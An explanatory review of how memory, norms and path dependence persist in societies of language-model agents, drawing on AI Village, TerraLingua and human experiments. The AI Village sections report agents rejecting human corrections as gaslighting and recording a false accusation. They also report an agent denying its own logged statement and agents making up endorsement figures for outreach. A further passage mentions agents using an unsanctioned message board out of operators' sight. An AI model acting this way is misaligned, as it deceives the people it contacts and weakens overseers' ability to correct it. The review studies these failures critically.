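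Accumulators returned to almost everything they had written, though much of it had degraded. Writers read mostly recent text, because they filled in headings such as "overview", "reflection" and "status" in one cycle for use in the next. Explorers left much of their text unread but relied on the list of names, which made up 36 per cent of the agents' reading in one run and 43 per cent in the other. Names such as "phenomenon_the_tenth_song" stay intact as long as the entry exists, so the list served as a memory that did not degrade.

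This upkeep depended on the operator's wording. Jones and Hauert report that without a directive such as "Explore and play!", agents tend to look around, find an empty store and conclude that there is nothing to do. When the directive included the words "Research create play!", they tended to start on project management or imitation academic papers. The agents chose how to maintain the store, but they maintained it because the operator had given them a standing instruction to continue.

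### Coherence beyond the life of an entry

Nothing in the store survives much beyond fifteen cycles, so agents must have rewritten or reinvented any theme that lasts longer. Jones and Hauert looked first at vocabulary, collecting names, capitalised phrases and coined words that appeared in only one of the ten runs. They counted a term as persistent if agents used it at least ten times over a span of at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. Because of the limit on gaps, an earlier use was probably still in the store, though perhaps damaged, whenever the term came up again.

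Names persisted best, some for almost an entire run, while coined words rarely lasted more than a few tens of cycles. Counting only terms found in a single run is meant to exclude words that the models would produce anyway, but with only ten runs it can exclude only the most common of these. The lists of leading terms include "Ghost-Orchard" and "Memory Palace", which look like inventions that agents handed on, but also "User", "Earth" and "Unlike", which do not. The method also ignored the names of entries, so it probably undercounts what the Explorers kept in use.

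A second analysis used the complete text of each run, which was between 75,000 and 149,000 words long. The researchers cut the text into pieces of 1,000 characters and used a separate model to convert each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings had similar lists. They then compared every pair of pieces and marked the most similar tenth as recurrences.

Suppose pieces 10, 11 and 12 of a text describe a garden, a flood and a trial, and pieces 210, 211 and 212 describe the same things in the same order. On a grid with the text along both axes, these three matches form a diagonal line. *Determinism* is the share of recurrences that lie on such lines, and so belong to a repeated sequence. *Entropy* here measures how varied the lengths of the lines are. Their product is high when a text repeats sequences of many different lengths. A text that only repeated one fixed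 passage would have high determinism and low entropy.

Jones and Hauert calculated both quantities for each distance between pieces and compared them with the values from 100 randomly shuffled copies of the same text. They expressed each difference in standard deviations of the shuffled values and summed the results for distances beyond 15 cycles. The total for the product was positive in all ten runs, ranging from 35.6 to 194.1. No storage strategy was clearly better by this measure, since the Accumulators ranged from 36 to 150, the Writers from 47 to 194, and the two Explorer runs scored 94 and 169.

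These results show that the order of the texts had long-range structure, but a shuffled copy is a weak baseline because it has no order at all. Agents who fill in the same headings in the same sequence every cycle would produce diagonal lines at any distance, whatever they wrote under the headings. The agents' texts also scored higher on both measures than the researchers' comparison set of human books, which included popular classics and obscure works. They were more repetitive than novels of similar length, and some of that repetition may come from the models. To separate this from repetition caused by the stored texts, researchers could empty the store halfway through a run and let the cycle numbers continue. Themes that came back anyway would have come from the models and the prompts.

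Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they had no condition without decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the agents' behavior. They interpret the persistence using the anthropologist Dan Sperber's argument that people reconstruct ideas each time they pass them on rather than copying them exactly. This fits the experiment, because an agent that rescues a fading entry has to guess the missing letters and choose which parts to restate. The content that lasts is what the models can easily reconstruct and tend to repeat, whether or not it is accurate.

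### Summaries that lose their doubts

Memory files in the AI Village do not decay, but the agents shorten them. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the project's daily runs, describes it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents and had grown to 27 by the time of her article. The agents work together for eight hours a day on goals that the operators usually set. Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, and her cases have no control group.

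Each session starts with a prompt that contains the agent's goal, recent chat, its memory file and a limited history of its computer use. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary.

Suppose an agent writes "checked the first two pages of the budget, looks right, totals not verified". The next summary shortens this to "checked the budget, looks right", and the one after that to "budget verified". Each step saves space and seems harmless, but the last version gives a later session no reason to check the budget again. Kozobarich reports that agents often catch such errors within a session, when they can compare a claim with their action logs. After several summaries, only the conclusion is left. An agent on Claude Opus 4.5 said that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative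 middle."

In the Bristol researchers' store, scrambled letters show a reader that a text is old and incomplete. A summary stays fluent however much it has lost, so its reader gets no such warning. An agent that forgets something outright may repeat work, which is wasteful but easy to notice. But if it remembers a doubtful finding as settled, it and any other agent that reads its documents will build on that finding.

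### Guides that nobody opened

The Village's agents write a great deal for their successors, including handoff notes, personal essays and poems. They also write onboarding guides, but do not point new agents to them. They compile lessons and later relearn them. The agents can now search the Village's history, but Kozobarich finds that this record still hasn't become part of how they work.

Better search is only a partial solution, because an agent searches only if it suspects there is something to find. In all the cases where agents used what others had left, something led them to look. SwarmWorld's agents came across the structures, and the agents in the decaying store saw the cycle number at the start of every turn. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the prompt told successful agents to check again. A newcomer has no similar cue to look for a guide in a shared folder unless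 somebody mentions the guide in the newcomer's prompt.

Leaving a guide unopened can be reasonable, because reading has drawbacks. In *TerraLingua*, the populations that could not see any artifacts survived longer.

The agents have tried to deal with this themselves. AI Digest's timeline of the project describes a day when they reorganised their memories around the idea that a rule against a serious mistake should become a checklist, a script or an automatic trigger. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 split its document of principles into a file of seven rules to read every session and a file about the failures behind them, to consult when needed. An agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocks duplicate chat messages by requiring a short four-part note before any message is sent. The agents also agreed on a shared index for finding one another's memory items, without adopting a single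 format for them.

Like a SwarmWorld controller, the script runs whether or not anyone remembers the reason for it. But it needs maintenance too, as does the index. Claude Opus 4.7's agent built tests to check whether it can retrieve its stored items, and these tests caught real defects. Separating rules from stories also has a drawback, because an agent that reads only the rule can't easily tell when the circumstances behind it have changed. Finding out whether any of this reduced repeated mistakes in later weeks would take a comparison with agents that lacked these tools.

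### The document that never existed

The Village's agents once hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, the agents took the correction for gaslighting. Their logs seemed to support them, because every hour of searching added more text that mentioned the document. The logs accurately recorded a long search and a discussion about whether the document was real, but neither was evidence that it existed.

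The agents then received the human correction as one message among many. Kozobarich describes a more general tendency in the Village to treat agreement as evidence, so a claim gains credibility when several agents repeat it, even if they all got it from the same source. She cites a similar error from the study *Agents of Chaos*. Two agents there rightly rejected a suspicious request, but both relied on the same identity signal, which an attacker might have compromised, and each took the other's agreement as additional confirmation.

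The incident was remembered after the search ended because an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it into a history of the Village. The history presents it as a formative moment in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A newcomer who reads this learns that people in authority may deny the truth. That lesson is more damaging than a belief in one missing file, and it could make the next correction harder to accept.

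An agent also recorded a false account after it had been corrected, during a game in which agents secretly rolled a die each day to determine who would sabotage a shared program. They voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day, an administrator who was in a position to know explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them later recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

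Original records did not always settle a dispute either. In the same game, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log. The Sonnet 4.5 agent replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and some agents looked for the message but could not find it. The agent that had first noticed the confession eventually apologised for spreading unverified information. A log can correct a false claim only if the agents who doubt the log can open it and find the relevant line themselves.

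### How a rejection became an endorsement

During a project on global poverty, the agents built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent back a polite rejection, which Kozobarich thinks was probably automated. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that their tool was useful, and wrote this supposed endorsement into memory as an essential part of all future outreach.

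By the end of the campaign, agents were making claims that had no basis in the reply. They told people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries in real time, that it had cut manual screening by 90 per cent, and that Heifer had highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.

The memory entry was probably the decisive step because it turned the endorsement from one agent's generous reading of an email, which anyone could have checked against the text, into an instruction to repeat a claim. Agents had to phrase that claim persuasively for each new recipient, and a more impressive version in one message could become the starting point for the next. Unlike a controller in SwarmWorld, the claim didn't have to work to stay in use. It would have failed only if someone had gone back to the email or asked Heifer.

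Deliberate deceit is another possible explanation. AI Village's blog post *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines this possibility across 16 models that had run for dozens to hundreds of hours. The project's staff had seen no case where an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied, but they had seen many self-serving falsehoods that the models should have recognised as false. This doesn't rule out deceit, because recorded reasoning doesn't fully show what produces a model's output, but the Heifer claim could have grown to its final size without it.

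### What deletion can and cannot remove

Automatic expiry would not have stopped the Heifer claim. When a store deletes text on a schedule, only what agents rewrite survives, whether or not it is true. The Village's agents kept restating the endorsement in their messages, so it would have survived. The original rejection would have expired because nobody had a reason to restate it. Expiry works better for information that agents stop using once it is out of date, such as an ant's scent trail.

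A claim that is still in use is hard to remove because it has usually spread by the time anyone objects. Deleting one memory file leaves copies in other agents' files, shared documents and sent emails. Operators also can't clean up a store they don't know about. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July had shared an unsanctioned message board.

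Deletion can also destroy the evidence for a correction. If the operators had erased the chat logs about the missing document, the agents' heroic version in the Village history would have become the main surviving account. A note beside that version, stating that the document never existed and linking to the logs, would reach the agents most likely to be misled. But the next round of summarising would have to keep both the note and its link.

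## How norms pass from one generation of agents to the next

The AI Village's heroic story about a missing document can mislead newcomers only as long as some file contains it. A norm can last without a file if newcomers learn it from the agents they meet, but then every generation has to pass it on. Decades before anyone built a language-model agent, psychologists measured how long norms last this way among people. They planted an arbitrary norm in a small group, replaced the members one at a time, and counted how many replacements the norm survived.

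### Planted norms in the laboratory

In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell used an optical illusion to study how norms pass between generations. A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move, and because there is no real movement to measure, people estimating the distance rely heavily on what others say. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, describe the version with the most social pressure. Each group had four members, three of whom were plants working with the experimenters. The plants reported movements of 15 to 16 inches, whereas people in groups without plants averaged about 4 inches. After each round of estimates, a real participant replaced one plant, so by the fourth round nobody in the group knew that the norm was invented.

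A "generation" in these experiments is the time between two replacements. The word usually implies full turnover, which takes four of these generations in a group of four.

Jacobs and Campbell found that estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every condition with plants, even the strongest ones, which they had thought might produce a norm that lasted without visible decline. Extra plants made little clear difference. The exaggeration outlasted the plants by several generations, so some participants must have learned it from people who had themselves been misled. But each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the people they had learned from, and these small reductions added up.

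Weick and Gilfillan (1971) gave groups of three men a task with a right answer. The experimenter announced a target number, and each man, without consulting the others, had to offer a number from 0 to 10 so that the three added up to the target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters assigned each group either an easy procedure or a complicated one, taught it to every newcomer, and continued for 11 generations. According to MacNeil and Sherif, groups with complicated procedures had changed to easier ones by the fourth generation, while groups with easy procedures kept them to the end, even though many others were just as easy.

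Suppose three men's offers must add up to 17, and the rule is that each offers a third of the target, rounded down, and the first man adds the remainder. They offer 7, 5 and 5, which hits the target. The rule would work equally well if the third man added the remainder instead, but if only he switches to that version, the group offers 7, 5 and 7 and misses by two. A man who abandons an easy rule on his own makes the group fail and gains nothing. Men have less reason to keep a complicated rule, because those who struggle to apply it miss the target anyway and would probably make fewer mistakes with an easier one. Both kinds of rule were arbitrary, so arbitrariness alone can't explain why the complicated ones faded sooner.

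### How much each generation keeps

A simple formula illustrates this kind of decay. Suppose a newcomer's estimate is a weighted average of the group's estimate and the one the newcomer would have given alone, with a weight of *w* on the group:

newcomer's estimate = w × group's estimate + (1 − w) × natural estimate

Subtracting the natural estimate from both sides gives

newcomer's deviation = w × group's deviation

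If each generation learns from the previous one in this way, the fraction of the planted deviation that remains after *n* generations is wⁿ. With w at 0.8, 33 per cent is left after five generations and 11 per cent after ten. If the natural level is 4 inches, a planted estimate of 15 inches would fall to 7.6 inches after five generations and 5.2 after ten. Small changes in w matter most when it is close to 1. Half the deviation disappears in about three generations when w is 0.8, about 14 when it is 0.95 and about 69 when it is 0.99.

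MacNeil and Sherif ran their own version of the light experiment, and their results can be used to test the formula. They suspected that the 1961 norm had collapsed because it was unrealistically narrow. The plants in 1961 had kept their estimates between 15 and 16 inches, whereas estimates in a group without plants spread over about 7 inches. In the new experiment, the plants' estimates also spread over 7 inches, centred on 12 inches in some groups and on 18 in others. The participants were high-school boys, who were told that military and space programmes needed the information. Each boy gave 30 estimates per generation. The table starts with the first generation without plants and shows the percentage of all estimates that fell within the plants' range.

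| Generation without plants | Mean, 12-inch norm | Within planted range | Mean, 18-inch norm | Within planted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 in | 91% | 15.9 in | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 in | 83% | 13.1 in | 28% |
| 4 | 9.9 in | 72% | 8.2 in | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 in | 37% | 7.0 in | 1% |
| 8 | 7.3 in | 27% | 6.5 in | 2% |

Groups that never had plants averaged about 4.8 inches over eight generations. Between the first and last rows of the table, the 12-inch groups kept 40 per cent of their deviation from that level, and the 18-inch groups kept 16 per cent. This corresponds to a w of about 0.88 for the moderate norm and 0.77 for the extreme one. Once all four members had been replaced, about 59 per cent of the deviation would remain for the moderate norm and about 35 per cent for the extreme one.

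A constant w fits these results only roughly. The norm in the 18-inch groups declined fastest at the start, when it was furthest from what the boys saw for themselves. In the 12-inch groups, the norm hardly changed for five generations and then declined. But there were only two groups in each condition, so one unusually stubborn or sceptical boy could account for much of the difference in timing.

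Estimates in the groups without plants stayed stable, but this does not show that the norm was transmitted, because newcomers would probably have given similar estimates without learning anything from the group. The tendencies of the shared model set a similar natural level in societies of language-model agents, so an experimenter who wants to estimate w should introduce a norm that the model rarely produces unprompted.

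Imitation raises w directly. Newcomers with no other information put more weight on the group, which is why an illusion suits this kind of experiment. Usefulness raises w when departing from the norm leaves newcomers immediately worse off, as with the easy rules in the number task, but w falls if they can find something better by themselves.

Punishment can also raise w, even for a norm that achieves nothing, because it leaves agents who break the norm worse off. But for punishment to continue, newcomers must learn to enforce the norm as well as follow it. If they only follow it, the norm may look secure until an agent breaks it and nobody punishes it.

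### Practice with a pointless taboo

Learning to enforce a norm takes practice, and agents can get some of that practice by enforcing a pointless rule. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using agents that contain no language model. Each agent is a separate neural network that starts out acting at random and adjusts its weights to earn more reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

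The agents forage for berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other things, so it has great difficulty learning which berry poisoned it.

Agents can also fire a "punishing beam", which normally makes the punisher lose 20 points and the target lose 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. An agent that punishes a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20.

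Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, a taboo on a poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played in each 1,000-step episode. The agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a taboo, but they did when it alone was taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects.

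For part of the training, groups with the additional, pointless taboo earned even more than groups with only the useful one. The researchers divided the training into ten periods and found a significant difference in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons.

The order in which agents learned explains the benefit. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, which had only lost them points. Then they became better at catching marked ones. They started to avoid taboo berries only once punishment had become likely. With two taboo colours, agents broke the rules more often at first, so there were more marked agents to practise on. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever it has eaten, but an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. In the later stages,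 agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although there were twice as many around them.

Agents in a group constantly influence one another, so the researchers also tested agents one at a time in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Those trained with the pointless taboo went after the marked agent more readily and were warier of the poisonous berry. This supports the explanation that practice improved individual skills. The evidence that more early punishment led to less poisoning later is less consistent. The correlation across 15 populations was strong with the useful taboo alone (−0.79), but weaker with both taboos (−0.39), where it could be due to chance.

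The pointless taboo had drawbacks. Each punishment of a marked agent reduced the group's total by 20 points, since the target lost 35 and the punisher gained only 15. Agents also spent effort policing a harmless berry. In the last four periods, groups with the extra taboo no longer had a significant lead. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), an earlier formal analysis, shows that groups with more pointless rules achieve higher payoffs if the rules themselves don't reduce payoffs. In the berry world they do, so each additional pointless rule would have to provide enough useful practice to make up for the loss.

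The experiment also had no turnover. It shows how a group can become good at enforcement, and a newcomer to such a group would probably learn its rules faster, but the experiment did not test this. The program marked every offender and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the agents did not have to agree on what counted as an offence or find a reason to act. Language-model agents would benefit less from practising enforcement, since their weights stay fixed while the world runs.

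### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let language-model agents develop a norm and pass it on. Twelve agents begin with 10 units each and play 12 rounds of a donation game. In each round, the program pairs the agents and makes one of each pair the donor. The recipient receives twice what the donor gives. The average holding would stay at 10 units if nobody gave anything and would reach 30,720 if every donor gave everything.

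No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect repayment from the agent it helps. But it sees what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Donors can therefore favour recipients that have been generous, which makes giving worthwhile if enough others do the same. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity.

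At the end of each generation, the program keeps the six agents with the most units and replaces the rest. It puts the survivors' strategies and scores into each newcomer's prompt, with an instruction to modify this advice to create its own strategy. Vallinder and Hughes ran five simulations of ten generations each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, using the same model for all the agents in a run.

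On average, only the Claude societies became more cooperative over the generations, in three of their five runs. First-generation donations averaged 50, 53 and 54 per cent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold will inevitably end in mutual selfishness. This is plausible, but they derived the threshold from the same five runs it is supposed to explain. Gemini societies sometimes improved for a while and then collapsed, and resources in all five GPT-4o runs declined slightly from an already low level.

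The models' own tendencies may have influenced these results, much as the natural estimate did in the experiments with the light. New agents running on Claude were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and those running on GPT-4o were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes describe this evidence as anecdotal and say that a proper test would place new agents in a population that stays the same. Selection may also have helped, because the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with only two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

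The inherited advice also became more complicated. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with a donation of 40 per cent and then to match the average of the donations it could see. An agent in the tenth generation planned to open with 62 per cent, gave different weights to three earlier donations, and penalised anyone who had given less than 24 per cent. It also planned to give more in the last rounds, but this instruction never took effect because agents don't know how many rounds there are. Newcomers could copy such an instruction indefinitely because it made no difference to their results.

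In another version, donors could spend their own units to punish recipients, and each unit spent destroyed two of the recipient's. Claude societies became richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four of some 7,200 if the figure covers all five runs. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to change the agents' strategies, but the runs varied so widely that chance could also explain the improvement. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, and their societies became much poorer. Punishment can help a norm survive, but only if agents use it sparingly enough that the losses don't outweigh the benefits of the cooperation it protects.

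The three models date from 2024 and differed sharply from one another in the same game, so these results don't predict how agents on current models would behave. The method also guarantees transmission, because the program shows the survivors' advice to every newcomer. In a world with a map, newcomers have to come across a norm before they can adopt it.

### Enforcement and panic in TerraLingua's research runs

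Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a community from the lab's research runs where a norm of sharing energy lasted more than 35 generations. The community relied on a text called "CollaborationStrategy01". When one agent began to spread deceptive texts and praise dominance, others broadcast warnings, destroyed the misleading texts and repeated the original protocol. Some also took energy from agents they considered disruptive. One announced, "I took energy from offspring15_child4_4 to discourage disruption."

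This norm had support both from a text that newcomers could read and from agents who defended it. Punishing others also benefited the punishers, who kept the energy they took. That makes enforcement easier to sustain but harder to distinguish from theft, because only the accompanying message differs. Without reruns that remove either the text or the punishments, nobody can tell which kept the norm going.

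Transmission can also make a norm more extreme. In another run, an artifact from turn 0 contained advice to be cautious because of "unknown dangers". By turn 9, agents were circulating an order not to approach food, and by turn 35 the claim had become "ALL FOOD AREAS ARE FATAL", although there was no such danger. Agents gave one another energy to issue more warnings, gathered less food, and eventually starved even though food was plentiful. In the formula, w was greater than 1 because each new version went further than the last.

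In Weick and Gilfillan's number task, a group using a bad procedure found out at once because it missed its target. An agent that obeys the food warning, by contrast, never gets the experience that would prove the warning wrong. A group can correct such a norm only if some agents break it and others learn what happened to them.

### The public world

Cognizant opened a live version of its world to the public in July 2026. Anyone with an API key, a code that lets a program use a language model, can add an agent. On the *TerraLingua* website, they set the agent's name, personality traits, motivational prompt and model, but they do not control it afterwards.

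*One Week Inside TerraLingua*, which Cognizant published on 4 August 2026, recounts some of the results. The company selected the most striking stories from one uncontrolled run of its own platform. The earlier experiment in *TerraLingua* compared several conditions with repeated runs, whereas the public world had a changing mix of models and prompts. Cognizant writes that none of the behaviours were designed, but outsiders could give their agents whatever aims they liked. The stories are examples of what can happen in such a world, but weak evidence of how often it happens or why.

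#### A planted scripture

Cognizant itself planted one artifact, a satirical scripture about search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank highly), with six joke commandments about ranking well with language models. Because Cognizant planted it, the episode is loosely comparable to the laboratory experiments. Only eight agents read the original, but over the following generations agents copied, debated and rewrote its commandments into more than 2,550 numbered practices. One sect claimed that invoking mercy would boost a text's ranking by 68 per cent, an apparently invented figure, and filled its writing with the word.

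A rival faction of 675 agents, who called themselves "Destroyers", then burned 98.6 per cent of the accumulated scripture in about 1,200 turns. The surviving scripture had little in common with the original. One text contained instructions to treat language models like humans, tell the truth, show one's work and respect consent. Another clause, written by AI agents, banned AI-generated content.

Cognizant presents this as a joke that grew into a shared ethical framework. But widely used language models also tend to recommend honesty and consent when they write about ethics, whatever the starting point. The scripture may have drifted back towards what the models write by default, just as the estimates of the light's movement drifted back towards 4 inches. If so, the planted text gave agents something to write about but had little effect on the norms they reached. The lab could check this by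 asking fresh agents on the same models to draft a code of conduct without seeing any scripture, and comparing the results.

The number of practices also doesn't show that agents followed them. A language model tends to add another item when it sees a numbered list, and an agent can do so without changing anything else it does. The burning of texts is better evidence of an effect on behaviour, because hundreds of agents spent turns on it when they could have been looking for food.

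#### A tradition of poetry

Another tradition began with one agent that wrote poems. The agent had a name but no personality instructions, so its owner did not explicitly ask for poetry, although a name alone can steer a language model. The habit spread through about 28 generations of descendants, who wrote nearly 6,000 poems, including haiku, sonnets and limericks. Within about 1,650 turns, they adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS". Cognizant estimates that agents read the poems 127,000 times, an average of about 21 times per poem.

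Young agents may have picked up the habit of writing poetry by finding their ancestors' poems nearby, receiving them in messages, or inheriting traits that made poetry more likely. Imitation would have become easier once there were many poems on the ground, since a language model is more likely to produce verse when its prompt contains verse. Agents also had little reason to abandon the tradition, because a poem can't be wrong in the way that a food map can. Writing poems did use up turns, however, and a member of a rival lineage said "Enough poetry. I breed." in dismissing the practice.

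A person later placed Omar Khayyam's *Rubaiyat* in the world, and only five agents read it. Eight agents read the planted scripture, which led to thousands of rules, so the number of first readers evidently did not determine which text would spread. The *Rubaiyat* may have spread less because the world already had a poetic tradition, or the scripture may have spread more because it was a list of commandments that agents could extend or dispute. Each text was tried only once, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

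#### A duty to breed

Cognizant traced one family line through 117 generations and found that it had developed quotas and schedules for breeding. Its members recorded their compliance in entries such as "Genetic duty 1/1". Dying agents published their genomes, the inheritable settings that shape an agent's character.

A duty to have offspring can spread even if many of those taught it reject it. Suppose a couple who accept the duty have six offspring, and only half of them accept it. Two believers then produce three, so the number of believers grows by half each generation. Agents who refuse to breed have no offspring to teach, so their view can survive only if the descendants of others adopt it.

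The two most widely read artifacts in the breeding culture were manifestos against it, one of which declared "All finite. All equal." Four agents signed a contract of consent before reproducing, and another broke off a mating because it refused to reproduce under coercion. These actions are stronger evidence of resistance than the number of readers, since an agent can read a manifesto and go on breeding. The family's record of 117 generations doesn't show that the quotas worked. Any line that lasts that long must have kept reproducing, whatever its members believed, and families that stopped would not have left such a record.

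#### Tombstones in the way

One agent in the public world had a high fertility score but never found a mate. Its only potential mate starved one square away because the tombstones of extinct families filled the space between them. These tombstones were physical obstacles that affected the two agents without their having to read a text or accept a norm, whereas artifacts in the research version were only text.

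In niche construction theory, this is ecological inheritance, and it can last without imitation or enforcement. We can't tell from Cognizant's anecdote how common such blockages were. But if tombstones stay in place permanently, each death leaves later agents with less room to move, including those who wouldn't have objected to the customs of the dead.

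## Why early choices can become hard to reverse

A simulated world's history is path dependent if the world would have ended up somewhere else had earlier events come in a different order. *Lock-in* is a state that agents acting on their own incentives will not leave, even if another state would serve them better. A tombstone that blocks a square for good is persistent, but its permanence does not show path dependence or lock-in, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise.

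A habit can last without meeting either definition. In the decaying store that Jones and Hauert built, agents in all ten runs started putting the cycle number in entry names. Every prompt contained that number, so the habit would probably have formed even if early events had gone differently. Agents may also have kept the habit because it worked well, which would be lock-in only if some other scheme would have worked better.

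*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) bases its definition of path dependence on probability theory. A process is *ergodic* if its long-run pattern is the same whatever happened along the way. David calls a process path dependent if it is not ergodic, so the effects of its past never disappear.

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) distinguishes between history affecting individual outcomes and history affecting the long-run pattern. If two political parties take turns at the top of the ballot paper, this year's order depends on last year's, but over many elections each party still comes first half the time. A simulation that stops early can show that one event affected the next hundred turns, but not that the effect would have lasted.

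### Drawing balls from an urn

The Pólya urn is a standard model of how early luck accumulates. An urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. The balls could represent agents' notes about food, with red for notes that count steps and black for notes that give coordinates. Each time an agent writes a note, it copies the format of a randomly chosen earlier one.

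The chance of drawing red three times in a row is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

because each red draw adds a red ball before the next one. The urn then contains four red balls and one black, so red has a share of 80 per cent. The next draw raises that share to 5/6 with probability 4/5, or lowers it to 4/6 with probability 1/5. Its expected value is

4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5

The expected share therefore stays at 80 per cent. The online lecture notes *Stochastic Processes and Financial Mathematics* prove that this holds at every step, so the expected final share is also 80 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the first draw.

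This is an average over many possible futures, and the share of red settles at a different level in each. Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, explains that the final share follows a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with four red and one black, the chance that red's final share is below *x* is x⁴. Black still has a 1 in 16 chance of ending in the majority, and red has a 34 per cent chance of ending with more than nine tenths.

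The same three draws matter much less if they come late. In an urn that already holds 100 balls of each colour, three reds in a row raise the expected final share of red from 50 to only 50.7 per cent.

This result depends on reinforcement. If each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, each colour's share returns to a half, whatever the early draws were. Page calls this the Balancing Process. Foragers that avoid crowded food patches would produce something similar, since each agent's choice depends on earlier ones but no patch stays popular for long.

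Page also points out that the order of the draws doesn't matter. Two reds and then a black leave the urn with the same contents as a black and then two reds, so the chances from then on are identical. By his stricter definition, the urn depends on history but is not path dependent. It is path dependent by David's definition, because the long-run share of red balls differs from one history to another.

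Mailler describes another property of the urn, which makes it hard to tell from a finished history whether early draws influenced later ones. A machine could pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, keep it hidden, and add a red ball with that probability at every step. It would produce every sequence of colours exactly as often as the urn does. Its early draws would give clues to the hidden number but have no influence on later draws.

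An observer can't tell the two apart by watching, no matter how many histories they collect. In a world of language-model agents, the hidden number might represent a fertile starting position or an unusual mix of personalities. Both varied between runs in *TerraLingua*.

### When one option takes everything

In the Pólya urn, the chance of adding a red ball equals red's share. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a generalisation in which the chance can be any function of the share. If agents favour the majority more than proportionally, so that a 60 per cent share gives red a 70 per cent chance of the next ball, red's share tends to grow. If the chance also exceeds the share at every higher share below 100 per cent, red can end up with almost all the balls.

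*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how self-interest can pull agents toward choices others have already made. In its model, agents arrive one at a time and adopt technology A or B. Each newcomer is equally likely to be of type R, which naturally prefers A, or type S, which naturally prefers B. Both types also gain more from a technology the more agents have already adopted it, which economists call *increasing returns*.

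Suppose the natural preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 2. With n_A earlier adopters of A and n_B of B, the payoffs are:

| Type of agent | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + 2 × n_A | 2 × n_B |
| S | 2 × n_A | 10 + 2 × n_B |

An S agent does better with A when

2 × n_A > 10 + 2 × n_B, or n_A − n_B > 5

The threshold is the strength of the natural preference divided by the gain per adopter, here 10/2 = 5. The explanatory page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the general form. Once A leads by six, S agents adopt it as well. R agents already did, so every newcomer adds to the lead and B never gains another adopter. If B gets six ahead, the same happens in its favour.

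Until one technology is six ahead, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. (This assumes that an agent facing a tie follows its natural preference.) If A leads by *d*, its chance of eventually winning is (6 + d)/12. That is 50 per cent at the start and 75 per cent if the first three agents are all of type R. From an even start, it takes 36 adoptions on average for one technology to get six ahead.

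In a Pólya urn, drawing three red balls early raises red's expected share, but any final mixture is still possible. Arthur's model instead ends with one technology taking all new adopters, because the chance that both keep attracting them forever is zero. If the first three adopters are R agents, who prefer technology A, then A is more likely to take the whole market.

The order in which agents arrive also affects the outcome, even when the agents and their preferences stay the same. Suppose there are six R agents and six S agents. If the R agents arrive first, they give technology A a lead of six, the S agents follow them, and all 12 adopt A. If the S agents arrive first, all 12 adopt B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets six adopters.

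The result depends on returns that keep increasing. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, gives the contrasting case of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. When returns diminish like this, agents switch to whichever technology is behind, and each technology's share stays close to half. Two technologies can also coexist if their returns increase at first and then level off.

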